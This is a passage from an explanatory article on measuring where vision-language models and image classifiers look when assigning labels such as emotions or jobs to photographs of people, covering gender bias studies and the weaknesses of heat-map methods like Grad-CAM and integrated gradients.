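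Dogan and colleagues suggest that reliance on hair could plausibly explain the drift. If it does, labels with higher hair scores should show more drift. The next table uses the counts published with the accuracy results, which cover fewer photographs than the percentages above and leave out people of unclear gender. The last column shows how much the odds of a female-presenting person (women divided by men) grew, which makes labels that started from different shares easier to compare.

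| Label | Collection | Hair score | Female before | Female after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | PHASE | 0.231 | 49% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Sports | PHASE | 0.231 | 9% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Happiness | PHASE | 0.224 | 50% | 77% | 3.3 |
| Anger | PHASE | 0.234 | 14% | 57% | 8.0 |
| Happiness | RAF-DB | 0.306 | 61% | 94% | 10.9 |
| Anger | RAF-DB | 0.304 | 34% | 84% | 10.6 |

Within PHASE, "happiness" has the lowest hair score but more drift than "sports" or "caring". "Anger" has the highest hair score and the most drift, but it has only 242 photographs, so the standard error of its hair score is about 0.008, nearly as large as the whole range of hair scores in PHASE. Hair scores are practically the same across the four labels, although their drift differs greatly. Four labels are too few to rule out a connection between hair score and drift, but these four don't support one.

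The direction of the drift also fits the hair explanation poorly. Most of the change is from photographs of men to pictures of women. If LLaVA-NeXT relied on a man's short hair and somehow passed that cue on, the next picture should be more likely to show a man.

It's also unclear how information about hair would pass through the loop. The generator receives only the description, not the photograph, and Dogan and colleagues report that most descriptions use neutral words such as "person" and "they", so the generator has to fill in the person's appearance. If it usually draws young women when a prompt mentions feelings, the loop will drift towards young women whichever region LLaVA-NeXT used.

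An experiment in the appendix supports this simpler explanation. Dogan and colleagues started the loop from a sentence such as "a person feeling happy", with no photograph, and ran it five times for each of seven emotions. The people in the results were mostly female-presenting, fairly young and light-skinned. The sample is too small for firm percentages, but it shows that the loop can produce the same kind of skew without hair from an original photograph.

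The low agreement between the gender labels of the original and generated people supports the same conclusion. Dogan and colleagues measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For gender in RAF-DB, kappa is 0.086 for happiness and 0.038 for anger. Kappa can't get near 1 when the totals shift this much (for happiness the ceiling is roughly 0.2), but the original person's gender clearly had little influence on the generated person's. If hair were preserving gender through the loop, the agreement should be higher.

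Hair could still influence the generated person's gender through the wording of the description. LLaVA-NeXT may describe a long-haired person's smile as "gentle" and a short-haired person's as "broad", and the generator may associate those words with different genders. One could test this by hiding the hair in each photograph, running the loop again and seeing whether the share of women changes. Dogan and colleagues recommend a similar check, with blurred hair, faces or backgrounds, as a way to reduce bias, but they don't report doing one.

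Splitting the regional scores by gender would also help. Dogan and colleagues chose gender as the focus of the regional analysis and introduce the results as covering gender groups, but neither the paper nor its appendix separates the regional scores for men and women. They separate only the accuracy results by gender. In PHASE, the model correctly labelled 87.6 percent of happy women and 76.6 percent of happy men, but 31.4 percent of angry women and 39.6 percent of angry men. Both differences fit the stereotype, although the one for anger is not statistically significant. The happiness gap could also arise because the women in these photographs smile more clearly. Regional scores for each gender might have helped to distinguish this explanation from stereotyping.

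### Hair and skin in edited faces

Hair plays a much larger part in the results of Datta and colleagues. They had two image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, edit 1,002 faces to look "gay" or "straight", and each request also included one of four ethnic labels. Classifiers trained to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones were right 83 to 88 percent of the time. When both sets of edits came from the same request, accuracy was 50 to 53 percent. The image models therefore made systematic changes, and the researchers analyzed the faces by region to locate these changes.

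These are the shares of attribution in percent:

| Region | Women, "gay" | Women, "straight" | Men, "gay" | Men, "straight" | All, "gay" | All, "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 35.4 | 36.7 | 52.1 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Hair | 48.7 | 48.5 | 27.2 | 22.0 | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| Neck | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Ears | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Nose | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
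| Eyebrows | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Mouth | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Eyes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

("Women" and "men" stand for the gender that a CLIP model assigned to each face.)

The table explains only the CLIP-based classifier, so it can't show what the models that edited the faces would use to label a person. Those models refused to answer in more than 90 percent of cases when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

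Skin and hair together receive 79 to 85 percent of the attribution, but they also cover most of a head. Datta and colleagues don't publish the areas. If hair filled 45 percent of the scored pixels for women and 25 percent for men, then in the "gay" edits it would get 1.08 times the average attribution per pixel for women and 1.09 times for men. The difference between hair's share of the attribution for women (48.7 percent) and for men (27.2 percent) would then be almost entirely due to area.

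Datta and colleagues conclude that hair does more to separate "gay" from "straight" faces for women than for men, and they connect this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. For women, hair's share of attribution is 48.69 percent under "gay" and 48.50 percent under "straight". These nearly equal shares don't rule out that hair separates the labels, because short hair could push the classifier towards "gay" as strongly as long hair pushes it towards "straight". The shares could also match because hair is a large region that collects attribution in every picture. Testing for the stereotype would require signed attributions and a measurement of whether the image models shortened the hair.

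The mouth has less than 1 percent of the attribution, even though the image models changed expressions. In a subset of the OpenAI edits, the "gay" and "straight" faces differed significantly in mouth width and openness. When Datta and colleagues kept only the middle 60 percent of faces by mouth opening, accuracy fell to 72 percent. Having fewer training pictures may explain some of the drop, but expression probably accounts for part of it. Lips are a small region, and a smile also changes the cheeks, which count as skin, so the evidence from a smile may appear in the table mostly as skin.

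The table has no background region, so Datta and colleagues checked the background separately. They cropped every picture to the face with a fixed margin and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy was 85 percent, about the same as before, and 52 percent on the control sets. The face and its immediate surroundings therefore contain enough information to tell the edits apart. A classifier trained on full pictures might still use the background, since the background may contain that information too. The margin may also include much of the hair, so the crops provide little evidence about hair and face separately.

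Another experiment in the same paper shows that a table of shares for only parts of the head can miss evidence elsewhere in the image. Datta and colleagues asked for faces "with a criminal record" or without one, and classifiers could tell the OpenAI edits apart 97 percent of the time. But many of the "criminal" pictures had mugshot backgrounds and police placards, and accuracy fell to 86 percent when the prompt prohibited these.

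A later step in the study gives more useful evidence about VLMs. Datta and colleagues had the Google and OpenAI models write short character sketches of the edited faces without telling them about the edits. The models more often gave jobs in fashion and theatre to faces with "gay" edits, and contact sports to faces with "straight" edits. Each starting face went through both kinds of edit, so differences between the original people can't easily explain this. But the edits changed hair, skin and expression together, so it isn't possible to tell from the sketches which of these mattered.

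### Lipstick, glasses and blond hair

Serianni and colleagues studied ordinary image classifiers rather than VLMs, but they trained the classifiers themselves, so they could change the training data. Their first test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied the share of training waterbirds shown on water from half to all, and tested every classifier on images with uninformative backgrounds.

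As the training data became more biased, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, meaning that less of the heat map overlapped with the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 81 to 21 percent. In relative terms, the score fell by 42 percent and the accuracy by 74 percent, although Serianni and colleagues describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. The test does show that heat moves off the bird when the training data makes the background a useful cue for the classifier. This is useful support for regional scores because the shortcut was built in on purpose. The scale is harder to interpret, since a uniform map would also score 0.42 on a bird that filled 15 percent of the picture.

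They then turned to CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits with masks for features such as eyes, nose, mouth and hair, and trained 20 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 to recognise 40 attributes. For each attribute, they compared its heat map with the one for "male". In this table, the correlation between the two predicted labels runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always go together or always exclude each other):

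| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Heatmap score with "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Black hair had the lowest heatmap score of any attribute, at 0.63. A score of 0.65 is therefore near the bottom of the range in these portraits, even though the scale starts at zero.

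The expected region for lipstick is the mouth, but the map also covers the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, and looks much like the map for "male". Serianni and colleagues conclude that the classifiers partly detect lipstick by detecting gender. The predictions for lipstick and gender have a correlation of 0.88, so that shortcut would work very well. A less troubling possibility is that some of the heat on the eyes could reflect eye make-up, which people who wear lipstick often wear too. The map shows only location, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

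**Eyeglasses.** The high score for glasses (0.86) probably does not indicate another gender shortcut, since the label's correlation with "male" is low. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the two labels used different features in the same place. To test this, they trained new classifiers for "male", some only on people with glasses and some only on people without. The heat was around the mouth for people with glasses and around the eyes for people without. The original classifiers therefore probably used the eyes for gender and the frames for glasses.

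For mustaches, the overlap is 0.94 for people whose label is not "male", and between 0.82 and 0.84 for men. The maps explain whichever answer the classifier gave, so for most women they explain the answer "no mustache". The classifiers apparently reach that answer largely from signs that the person is a woman, rather than from a bare upper lip. An average over everyone would have hidden this difference, which is another reason to want the split that Dogan and colleagues left out.

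Blond hair and wavy hair both have hair as their expected region and have about the same correlation with "male", but the map for blond hair overlaps more with the map for "male", mainly around the eyes. Serianni and colleagues retrained the classifiers on subsets of the data in which the correlation with "male" was weaker or stronger. The overlap rose and fell with the correlation for wavy hair (a rank correlation of 0.785), but didn't change with it for blond hair (0.007).

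They infer that some unlabelled feature connects blond hair to gender, and warn that rebalancing the data might not remove the bias. Eyebrow colour is a simpler possible explanation. Fair-haired people often have fair eyebrows, so eyebrows can help a classifier judge hair colour, whatever the gender balance of the data. If so, the heat near the eyes marks legitimate evidence for "blond" that happens to overlap with a hot area of the "male" map.

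Serianni and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with a different network, EfficientNetV2, and found very similar trends. They left out the masks for background, clothes and skin, so these results don't cover those regions.

### Male and female nurses

Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, studied how VLMs assign a label that needn't depend on gender. They showed LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) photographs from FACET, each cropped to one person, and asked questions such as whether the main figure was a nurse. Their heat maps resemble Grad-CAM maps but come from middle layers of the language model.

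In their examples, the heatmaps for female nurses mostly highlight clothing, posture and background, while those for male nurses highlight the face and skin more. If this holds generally, the models label women as nurses based on uniform and surroundings, but a man's gender also affects his label.

The examples alone can't establish that, and Ji and colleagues didn't score faces or uniforms across the collection. Instead, for each photograph, they kept only the image tokens with high attribution for the job question, then asked the model about the person's gender. If the model could no longer confirm the gender, the photograph got a high "fairness score", because the tokens behind the job answer apparently contained little information about gender. They also asked about the opposite gender, which caught cases where the model was agreeing with everything.

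The table shows the results for nurses and repairmen, always as the figure for men minus the figure for women:

| Model | Nurse: accuracy | Nurse: fairness score | Repairman: accuracy | Repairman: fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.100 | −0.150 | 0.164 | 0.467 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.072 | −0.079 | 0.261 | 0.540 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −0.162 | −0.105 | 0.188 | 0.359 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | −0.124 | −0.300 | 0.152 | 0.448 |

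All four models recognised female nurses more often than male nurses, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the important tokens contained more gender information when the nurse was a man. Both differences were reversed for repairmen. Ji and colleagues report the 12 jobs with the widest gender gaps for each model. In all 48 cases, the important tokens contained more gender information for the gender that the model recognised less often, including the 13 cases in which it recognised women more often. These cases aren't independent, because the models are closely related and many jobs appear more than once, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the pattern.

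The accuracy gap and the difference in fairness score agree much less well in size than in sign. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the accuracy gap is 24 points for machinists and 26 for repairmen, but the differences in fairness score are 0.007 and 0.540. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that only the sign is reliable, and attribute this to tokens that contain both kinds of information. A token over a uniform can include information about the face because the vision encoder mixes patches.

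The method itself could also produce part of the pattern, because the maps explain the answer the model gave, and that answer is more often "no" for the group with lower accuracy. A map for a male nurse may therefore show why the model rejected "nurse", while most maps for female nurses show why it accepted the label. Rejecting the label because of a man's face would still be the bias in question, but averaging both kinds of map makes the groups harder to compare.

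The other feature is the fixed cut-off for choosing tokens. Heat values have no natural unit, so some maps will have more tokens above the cut-off than others. If photographs of male nurses keep more tokens, the model will confirm their gender more easily because more of the picture is left. Ji and colleagues don't report how many tokens were kept for each group. Keeping the same number in every photograph would remove the problem.

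The photographs of men and women may also differ in what surrounds the person. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that masking 10 percent of objects changed measured gender bias by 20.1 percent on average in LLaVA-OneVision and by 16.6 percent in a CLIP model. Large changes in lighting, which has little connection with gender, had little effect. If the female nurses in FACET appear in hospital wards more often than the male nurses, the models have better background evidence for the women, and the maps would differ for that reason alone.

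### Comparing the results

Wherever these studies name an expected region, the heat extends well beyond it, onto the background for emotions and the eyes for lipstick. The three studies that compared men with women, or people labelled "male" with everyone else, found different patterns for the two groups. These differences make the missing split in Dogan and colleagues' scores more important, because similar averages could conceal opposite patterns.

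Agreement on anything more specific is hard to establish, because the studies explain different models and measure different things:

| Study | Model explained | Regions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | A VLM, from its vision encoder | Hair, face, body, background | Density share |
| Datta and colleagues | A classifier built on CLIP | Eight parts of the head | Share of attribution |
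| Serianni and colleagues | Classifiers trained on portraits | Facial features and hair | Attention-IoU |
| Ji and colleagues | VLMs, from their language model | None | Gender information in the hottest tokens |

Hair in the RAF-DB portraits receives 8 percent less attribution per pixel than its baseline, while women's hair in the edited faces receives almost half of the total attribution. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is an average per pixel and the second is a total. If women's hair covered 45 percent of the head, the invented figure used earlier, its attribution per pixel would be only 8 percent above the average for the whole head. Without the real areas, nobody can tell whether the two results disagree.

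The role of the face also differs between studies. Heat on the face counts in a model's favour when the label is "happy", because the face is the proper evidence for that label, but it counts against the model when the label is "nurse", because Ji and colleagues treat the face as a source of gender information. Ranking models overall by how much they use faces would therefore be meaningless.

None of the four studies changed one region of a photograph and checked whether a VLM still gave the same label. Ji and colleagues came closest. They had the model answer questions from a reduced set of image tokens, but they asked about gender. Asking again whether the person was a nurse, using the same tokens, would have shown whether those tokens were enough for the original answer. Asking with those tokens removed would have shown whether they were necessary.

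## Why a heat map can point to the wrong region

Suppose a VLM labels the woman at the birthday party "happy" only because of her smile. Even if the analyst has drawn perfect masks, the heat map may put much of its heat on the wall behind her. This can happen because the model passes information between patches and gives some patches attention that the answer doesn't need. The attribution method can also introduce errors. Depending on the cause, the heat map can give too much weight to the background, the person, or whatever is light in colour.

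### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of the question, even though the answer does not need it. In language models, the start-of-text token and punctuation marks are typical sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found sinks among image tokens too. In the attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches were bright whether the word was "knife" or "cup".

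These patches have unusual vectors. One or two entries are enormous, and they are the same entries that are enormous in the vector of the opening marker. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1415 and 2533. For a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, the researchers compute

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of those special entries. The denominator is the typical size of an entry in the same vector. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20.

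Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sinks, and the model's performance hardly changed. When they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens instead, performance dropped significantly. Blocking the sinks has little effect because the model multiplies each attention weight by a transformed version of the token's vector, and for sinks the result is small. A patch with 30 percent of the attention can therefore add less to the answer than a patch with 2 percent.

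Most sinks lie in the background, largely because the background covers most of the image. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5 percent of sinks lay in the background, but so did 82.9 percent of all image tokens. On MS-COCO the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. Still, a VOC sink was only a little over half as likely as a random token to lie on an object, and a few sinks can hold a lot of attention. If sinks on the wall hold half of the total attention and the face has 30 percent of the rest, the face's mass share drops to 15 percent.

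Picking a later layer of the language model doesn't help, because sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last. To find them, the analyst can make attention maps for several unrelated words in the same answer. A patch that is equally bright for "happy", "the" and "photograph" may be a sink, which the analyst can confirm with $\phi$ before reporting the regional scores with and without the sinks. It also helps to select attention heads, because averaging over all of them mixes heads that focus on relevant objects with heads whose maps are vague. Kang and colleagues found that heads with most of their image attention outside the sinks tended to focus on relevant objects, and that blocking image attention in those heads hurt performance more than blocking it in random ones.

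*Seeing but Not Believing* uses a cruder filter, which replaces a patch's attention value with the average of its neighbours' values if it is more than ten times the highest of them. The paper attributes these stray patches to textures or edges that resemble those of the real evidence, rather than to sinks. The filter should still remove isolated sinks, but it would miss two sinks side by side.

Without such a correction, an attention map can mislead. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports attention maps that did worse than chance at marking the spot the model itself pointed to, and attributes this to attention sinks.

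Darcet and colleagues reported in 2023 that large vision transformers store information about the whole image in a few background patches, whose vectors become unusually large. Such a patch may look like a sink on a heat map but may still hold information about the image. If the encoder has stored something about the smile there, the language model may use that patch, and deleting its token could change the label. Grad-CAM is also sensitive to these patches because it multiplies every patch's value in a channel by the same weight, so one extreme value can dominate the map.

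### Information that moves between patches

The encoder mixes information between patches throughout its layers, and storing information in a few patches is an extreme case of this. A heat map made at layer 9 shows which grid positions mattered at that layer, but the information at those positions may have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

A toy model shows how far this can go. Take two patches, the mouth and the wall, and let only the mouth carry a signal of 1 for "smiling". In each layer, a patch keeps 80 percent of its own signal and takes 20 percent of the other's. After $n$ layers the signals are

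$$m_n = \tfrac12\,(1 + 0.6^n) \qquad\qquad w_n = \tfrac12\,(1 - 0.6^n)$$

for the mouth and the wall. After one layer they are 0.8 and 0.2, after three 0.61 and 0.39, and after nine 0.505 and 0.495. If the logit of "happy" depends equally on both positions, a heat map at the ninth layer gives the wall almost half of the heat. Yet repainting the wall would have no effect on the signal, since all of it came from the mouth.

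Real encoders don't mix patches this evenly, because each layer adds to a patch's existing vector and attention draws on particular patches. But the error should be in the same direction, with mixing pulling every region's score towards the uniform baseline. This raises the scores of the regions that matter least and lowers the score of the one that matters most.

Strong, even mixing of information across patches could explain why Dogan and colleagues' regional averages are all close to the baseline, but not why their scores varied so much between portraits. That variation would fit better with information being stored in a few scattered patches.

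An analyst can measure the mixing directly by changing one region of the photograph and recording how much the vectors elsewhere change. Let $h_p(x)$ be the vector of patch $p$ at the layer of the heat map, and let $\tilde x$ be the same photograph with a neutral mouth instead of the smile. The relative change is

$$c_p = \frac{\lVert h_p(x) - h_p(\tilde x)\rVert}{\lVert h_p(x)\rVert}$$

If $c_p$ is close to zero everywhere on the wall, heat there doesn't reflect the smile. If $c_p$ is large there, the heat could reflect either the wall or the smile, though even a large change may not affect the label. Repeating the measurement at several layers would show how early a layer the analyst needs to use.

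Another solution is to trace the attribution back to the pixels, as integrated gradients and the optimised masks of Xing and colleagues can do. At that stage the model has not yet mixed information between positions, so the pixel locations are reliable, but the drawback is noise. Draelos and Carin (2020) write in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that maps computed from gradients at the pixels often look so much like white noise that maps for different labels are hard to tell apart. This matters less for regional scores than for heat maps viewed as pictures, because averaging over a whole region, such as a face, removes some of the noise.

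Mixing also limits any test that removes tokens instead of pixels. Blocking the image tokens at the position of the face does not remove any information about the face that has already reached other tokens.

### When Grad-CAM averages the gradients

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over the grid can move heat to the wrong place even if no mixing has occurred.

For example, a single channel might have the value 1 at both the mouth and the wall. The gradient of the "happy" logit is 2 at the mouth and 0 at the wall, so only a higher value at the mouth would raise the logit. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average of the two gradients, which is 1, so both patches score 1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 2 for the mouth and 0 for the wall.

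Other gradients with the same activations cause other errors:

| Gradient at mouth, wall | Grad-CAM at mouth, wall | Own gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

In the second row, the wall lowers the logit for "happy" but gets the same positive score as the mouth. In the third row, Grad-CAM returns an empty map although both patches affect the logit.

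Draelos and Carin propose the product in the last column as a replacement, under the name HiResCAM. In the notation used for Grad-CAM earlier, it is

$$H^{\tau} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y_\tau}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

This map is provably exact for convolutional networks (an older type of image classifier) whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. In such a network, the score of a class is a constant plus a weighted sum of that convolutional layer's activations. The gradients are the weights, so multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the terms in that sum.

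A VLM isn't in that family, because many more layers with attention and other non-linear steps lie between layer 9 of the encoder and the logit of "happy", and the proof doesn't cover them. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee even for convolutional networks with two fully connected layers at the end. The averaging is harmless if the network itself averages each channel over the grid before its final layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position and the two methods agree.

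Grad-CAM can highlight a region where a channel is active even if that activity doesn't affect the label. In photographs of people, that region can be the person. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of maps for the same network and image. For the label "person", the workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the person in 65 percent of answers and the HiResCAM map in 22 percent. Grad-CAM's map also overlapped more with the person's outline (29.4 percent against 23.5 percent for HiResCAM in one of the two networks). HiResCAM is exact for these networks, so Grad-CAM made the network look better grounded than it was, an error that is easy to miss because analysts hope to see good grounding.

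In chest scans the error went the other way. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two findings in the lungs, where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. (Here the network was of another design, and it is less certain that HiResCAM was right.)

Both maps use the same gradients, so the second takes almost no extra computation. If hair scores 0.23 under both, the averaging didn't cause that score. If the scores differ, it's unclear which to trust, because the averaging also reduces noise.

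Deletion and insertion tests can help an analyst choose between heat maps, but the two tests may disagree. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared averaged gradients (Grad-CAM), position-by-position products and maps made by masking squares of the image, all on networks that outline objects. The masking maps did best in the deletion test and the Grad-CAM maps in the insertion test. Sakib and colleagues note that insertion tends to favour broader maps, so they don't rank methods by it alone. An analyst who ran only the insertion test would probably pick Grad-CAM because its broad maps score well.

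### Black baselines and dark skin

Integrated gradients have a different weakness, which matters most when the analyst compares groups of people. A pixel's attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the baseline. With the black baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, a black pixel gets zero attribution however strongly the model responds to it, and dark hair and dark skin get little attribution for the same reason.

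Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w_i$. The gradients are then constant, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now take two portraits in which the face and the background are equally large and have equal weights. The background has a brightness of 0.5 in both. One person's face has a brightness of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. These are the face's shares of the absolute attribution:

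| Baseline | Lighter face | Darker face |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 62% | 29% |
| White | 29% | 62% |
| Mid-grey | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white, absolute values averaged | 50% | 50% |

The model processes both portraits the same way. With a black baseline, though, it appears to rely mainly on the face for the lighter-skinned person and mainly on the background for the darker-skinned person. An analyst could easily publish that as evidence of racial bias. With a white baseline, the pattern reverses. A mid-grey baseline gives similar results for both people, but the heat map shows no contribution from the background because the background is also mid-grey.

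A black baseline can also hide a real difference. If a model relied more on the faces of darker-skinned people, the baseline could lower their face scores just enough to make the groups look equal.

The zero for a black pixel is calculated correctly, because black hair looks the same in the photograph and in the baseline. But the model may still rely heavily on the hair being black, so the zero doesn't show that it ignores the hair. Datta and colleagues used integrated gradients to calculate the hair shares in edited faces, so comparing those shares across people with different hair colours would require the same care.

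No other baseline is neutral in every respect:

- A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the broad colour of each region, so most of the effect of skin tone cancels. Attribution then goes to fine detail, such as the edges of the lips. Smooth areas get little on anyone, and a badly lit face with low contrast gets less than a well-lit one. Zaqy and Bent used a blurred baseline for one of their tasks.
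- Other photographs from the same collection can serve as baselines, with the attributions averaged over many of them. If most of the people in the collection have light skin, a dark face will differ more from the typical baseline than a light one, and it may get too much attribution.
- Averaging the results for black and white works in the example because the distances to black and to white always add up to 1. The analyst has to take absolute values first, since averaging the signed values gives the same result as a mid-grey baseline. In a real network the gradients differ along the two paths, so the correction is only approximate.

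The most useful check is to compare the groups using both a black and a white baseline. If the gap between the groups changes sign, as it does in the table, the baseline is producing the gap. The analyst should also report the baseline's actual colour. Many programs subtract an average colour from the image before passing it to the model, so a baseline of zeros may be a mid-tone rather than black.

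### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Some heat maps depend mostly on the photograph and hardly at all on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this in 2018. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and made the heat maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if a map still outlines the right object, its shape must come from the photograph and the heat-map method. They also tested heat maps from networks trained on randomly assigned labels.

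As Draelos and Carin summarise the results, three methods still produced convincing maps, namely Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and the product of each pixel with its gradient. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed. (Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, so a pass for one doesn't carry over to the other.)

A heat map can pass this check and still highlight the wrong region. In the two-patch example, Grad-CAM gives the wall as much heat as the mouth, yet it would pass because new weights would change the average gradient and therefore the map. The check catches maps that ignore the weights, but it misses Grad-CAM's error, which comes from averaging away detail in the gradient.

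The same idea works on regional scores. The analyst keeps the photographs and masks, randomises the model, and recomputes the density shares, using the logit of "happy" even though the randomised model would never output that word. If the body still scores 0.27, that score depends more on how people appear in photographs than on the VLM. Several random versions are better than one, since a single set of random weights may give a region a high score by chance.

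In a VLM, we can also randomise only the language model and keep the trained vision encoder, which may give faces distinctive vectors. Heat might then gather on faces even though nothing connects them with the word "happy" any more. Subtracting that face score from the original one would give a better estimate of what the label contributes.

### Photographs for which the answer is known

To test whether a heat map is right, and not just dependent on the model's weights, the analyst needs cases where the region the model used is known for certain. An outline drawn by a person can't provide this. Draelos and Carin point out that a network may recognise a train by the tracks, in which case a faithful map should highlight the tracks. A method that highlighted the train instead would score higher against a person's outline of the train, but it would be wrong about what the network used.

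Zaqy and Bent designed their network so that one half of each test image can't change the predicted direction. That half passes through its own branch, which affects only the length of the output. On one task, Grad-CAM still assigned most of its heat to that half.

That is probably a worst case for VLMs. In 35 further runs, the error shrank as the two kinds of information shared more of the network, and in a VLM they share nearly all of it. But a similar error occurs in VLMs when a face raises the scores for "happy" and "sad" equally and the heat map is computed only for "happy".

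We can't be certain which region a finished VLM uses, as we could if we had built it to use a particular one, but experiments on the images can come close. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues start with X-rays on which experts have marked the relevant region. They keep only the questions for which editing the image shows that this region drives the model's answer. For those questions, the experts' region and the model's region should agree, so a heat map that misses it is wrong.

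This design would also work well for photographs of people. An analyst could collect one set of photographs in which giving the person a neutral expression changes the label from "happy" to "neutral" but replacing the background does not, and a second set in which only replacing the background changes the label. A trustworthy method should give the face a high score in the first set and a low score in the second. The analyst needs both sets because a method that simply favours faces would do well on the first and fail on the second. However, these photographs are clear cases, and the method may do worse where several regions each contribute a little.

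### Attention on the evidence and a wrong answer

For attention maps, the outcome of such tests seems to depend on the photograph. According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that faithfulness varies from input to input, and that in one frequent pattern none of the regions with high attention is necessary on its own.

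The party photograph could easily produce that pattern. If the smile and the balloons are each enough for "happy", the label stays the same when the analyst removes either one. Each region then looks unimportant, and the analyst has to remove both to see that the model used them. Deleting one region at a time would therefore make an attention map look unfaithful even if it had correctly marked both.

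In other cases, attention can accurately identify the regions a model relies on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model on V\* Bench, a set of questions about details in images. Masking the regions with the most attention cut its accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7 percent. But the attention came from a part of the model meant to find the relevant regions, so the result is weak evidence about attention in an ordinary VLM.

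In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three model families, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Masking the top 30 percent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models relied on those patches. But a concentrated attention map is no reason to trust the label, because concentration had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 cases, the correlation was 0.001, with a 95 percent interval from −0.034 to 0.036.

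Attention can be on the right region even when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* used VisualCOT, a set of questions for which people have drawn boxes around the evidence in each image, and compared the attention that each layer gave to patches inside and outside the boxes. In the deeper layers, the patches with the evidence received much more attention than the others, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model read the brand name "logitech" and added a "nano receiver" that wasn't in the picture, probably because the two often occur together in text.

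These maps varied greatly by layer. Attention was almost uniform in the first layer, showed no clear pattern around layers 6 to 11, and concentrated on the evidence around layers 16 to 26. The paper's method therefore uses about 100 annotated images to select the tenth of the layers that best match the boxes. That is sensible for finding evidence, but it would be circular in a study of grounding. If an analyst picks the layers whose attention best matches the face, the face will score well whether or not the label depends on it.

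Other recent work also reports that attention doesn't always match a model's output. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave nearly identical amounts of attention to real objects and objects it had invented, then found the same pattern in three more VLMs. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), some attention maps highlighted the right region while the text described it wrongly.

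Attention can still affect the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) corrected some wrong answers by strengthening the attention to the object in question. *Seeing but Not Believing* raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models by highlighting, in the image itself, the regions that already had the most attention in the selected layers. The evidence was useful to these models, but it had too little influence on their answers before these changes.

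A VLM might label the woman at the party "happy" because of the balloons while its attention is on her smile. The map and the label would then agree, so a reader couldn't detect the error from them. If the label were "neutral" with the same heat map, the mismatch would be obvious.

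## Testing regions by removing, isolating or changing them

An analyst who suspects that the balloons produced the label "happy" can hide them and run the model again. If the label changes, the balloons were necessary for it. To test whether the balloons are sufficient, the analyst can show the model only that region and check whether it still produces the same label.

### When hair and face are each enough

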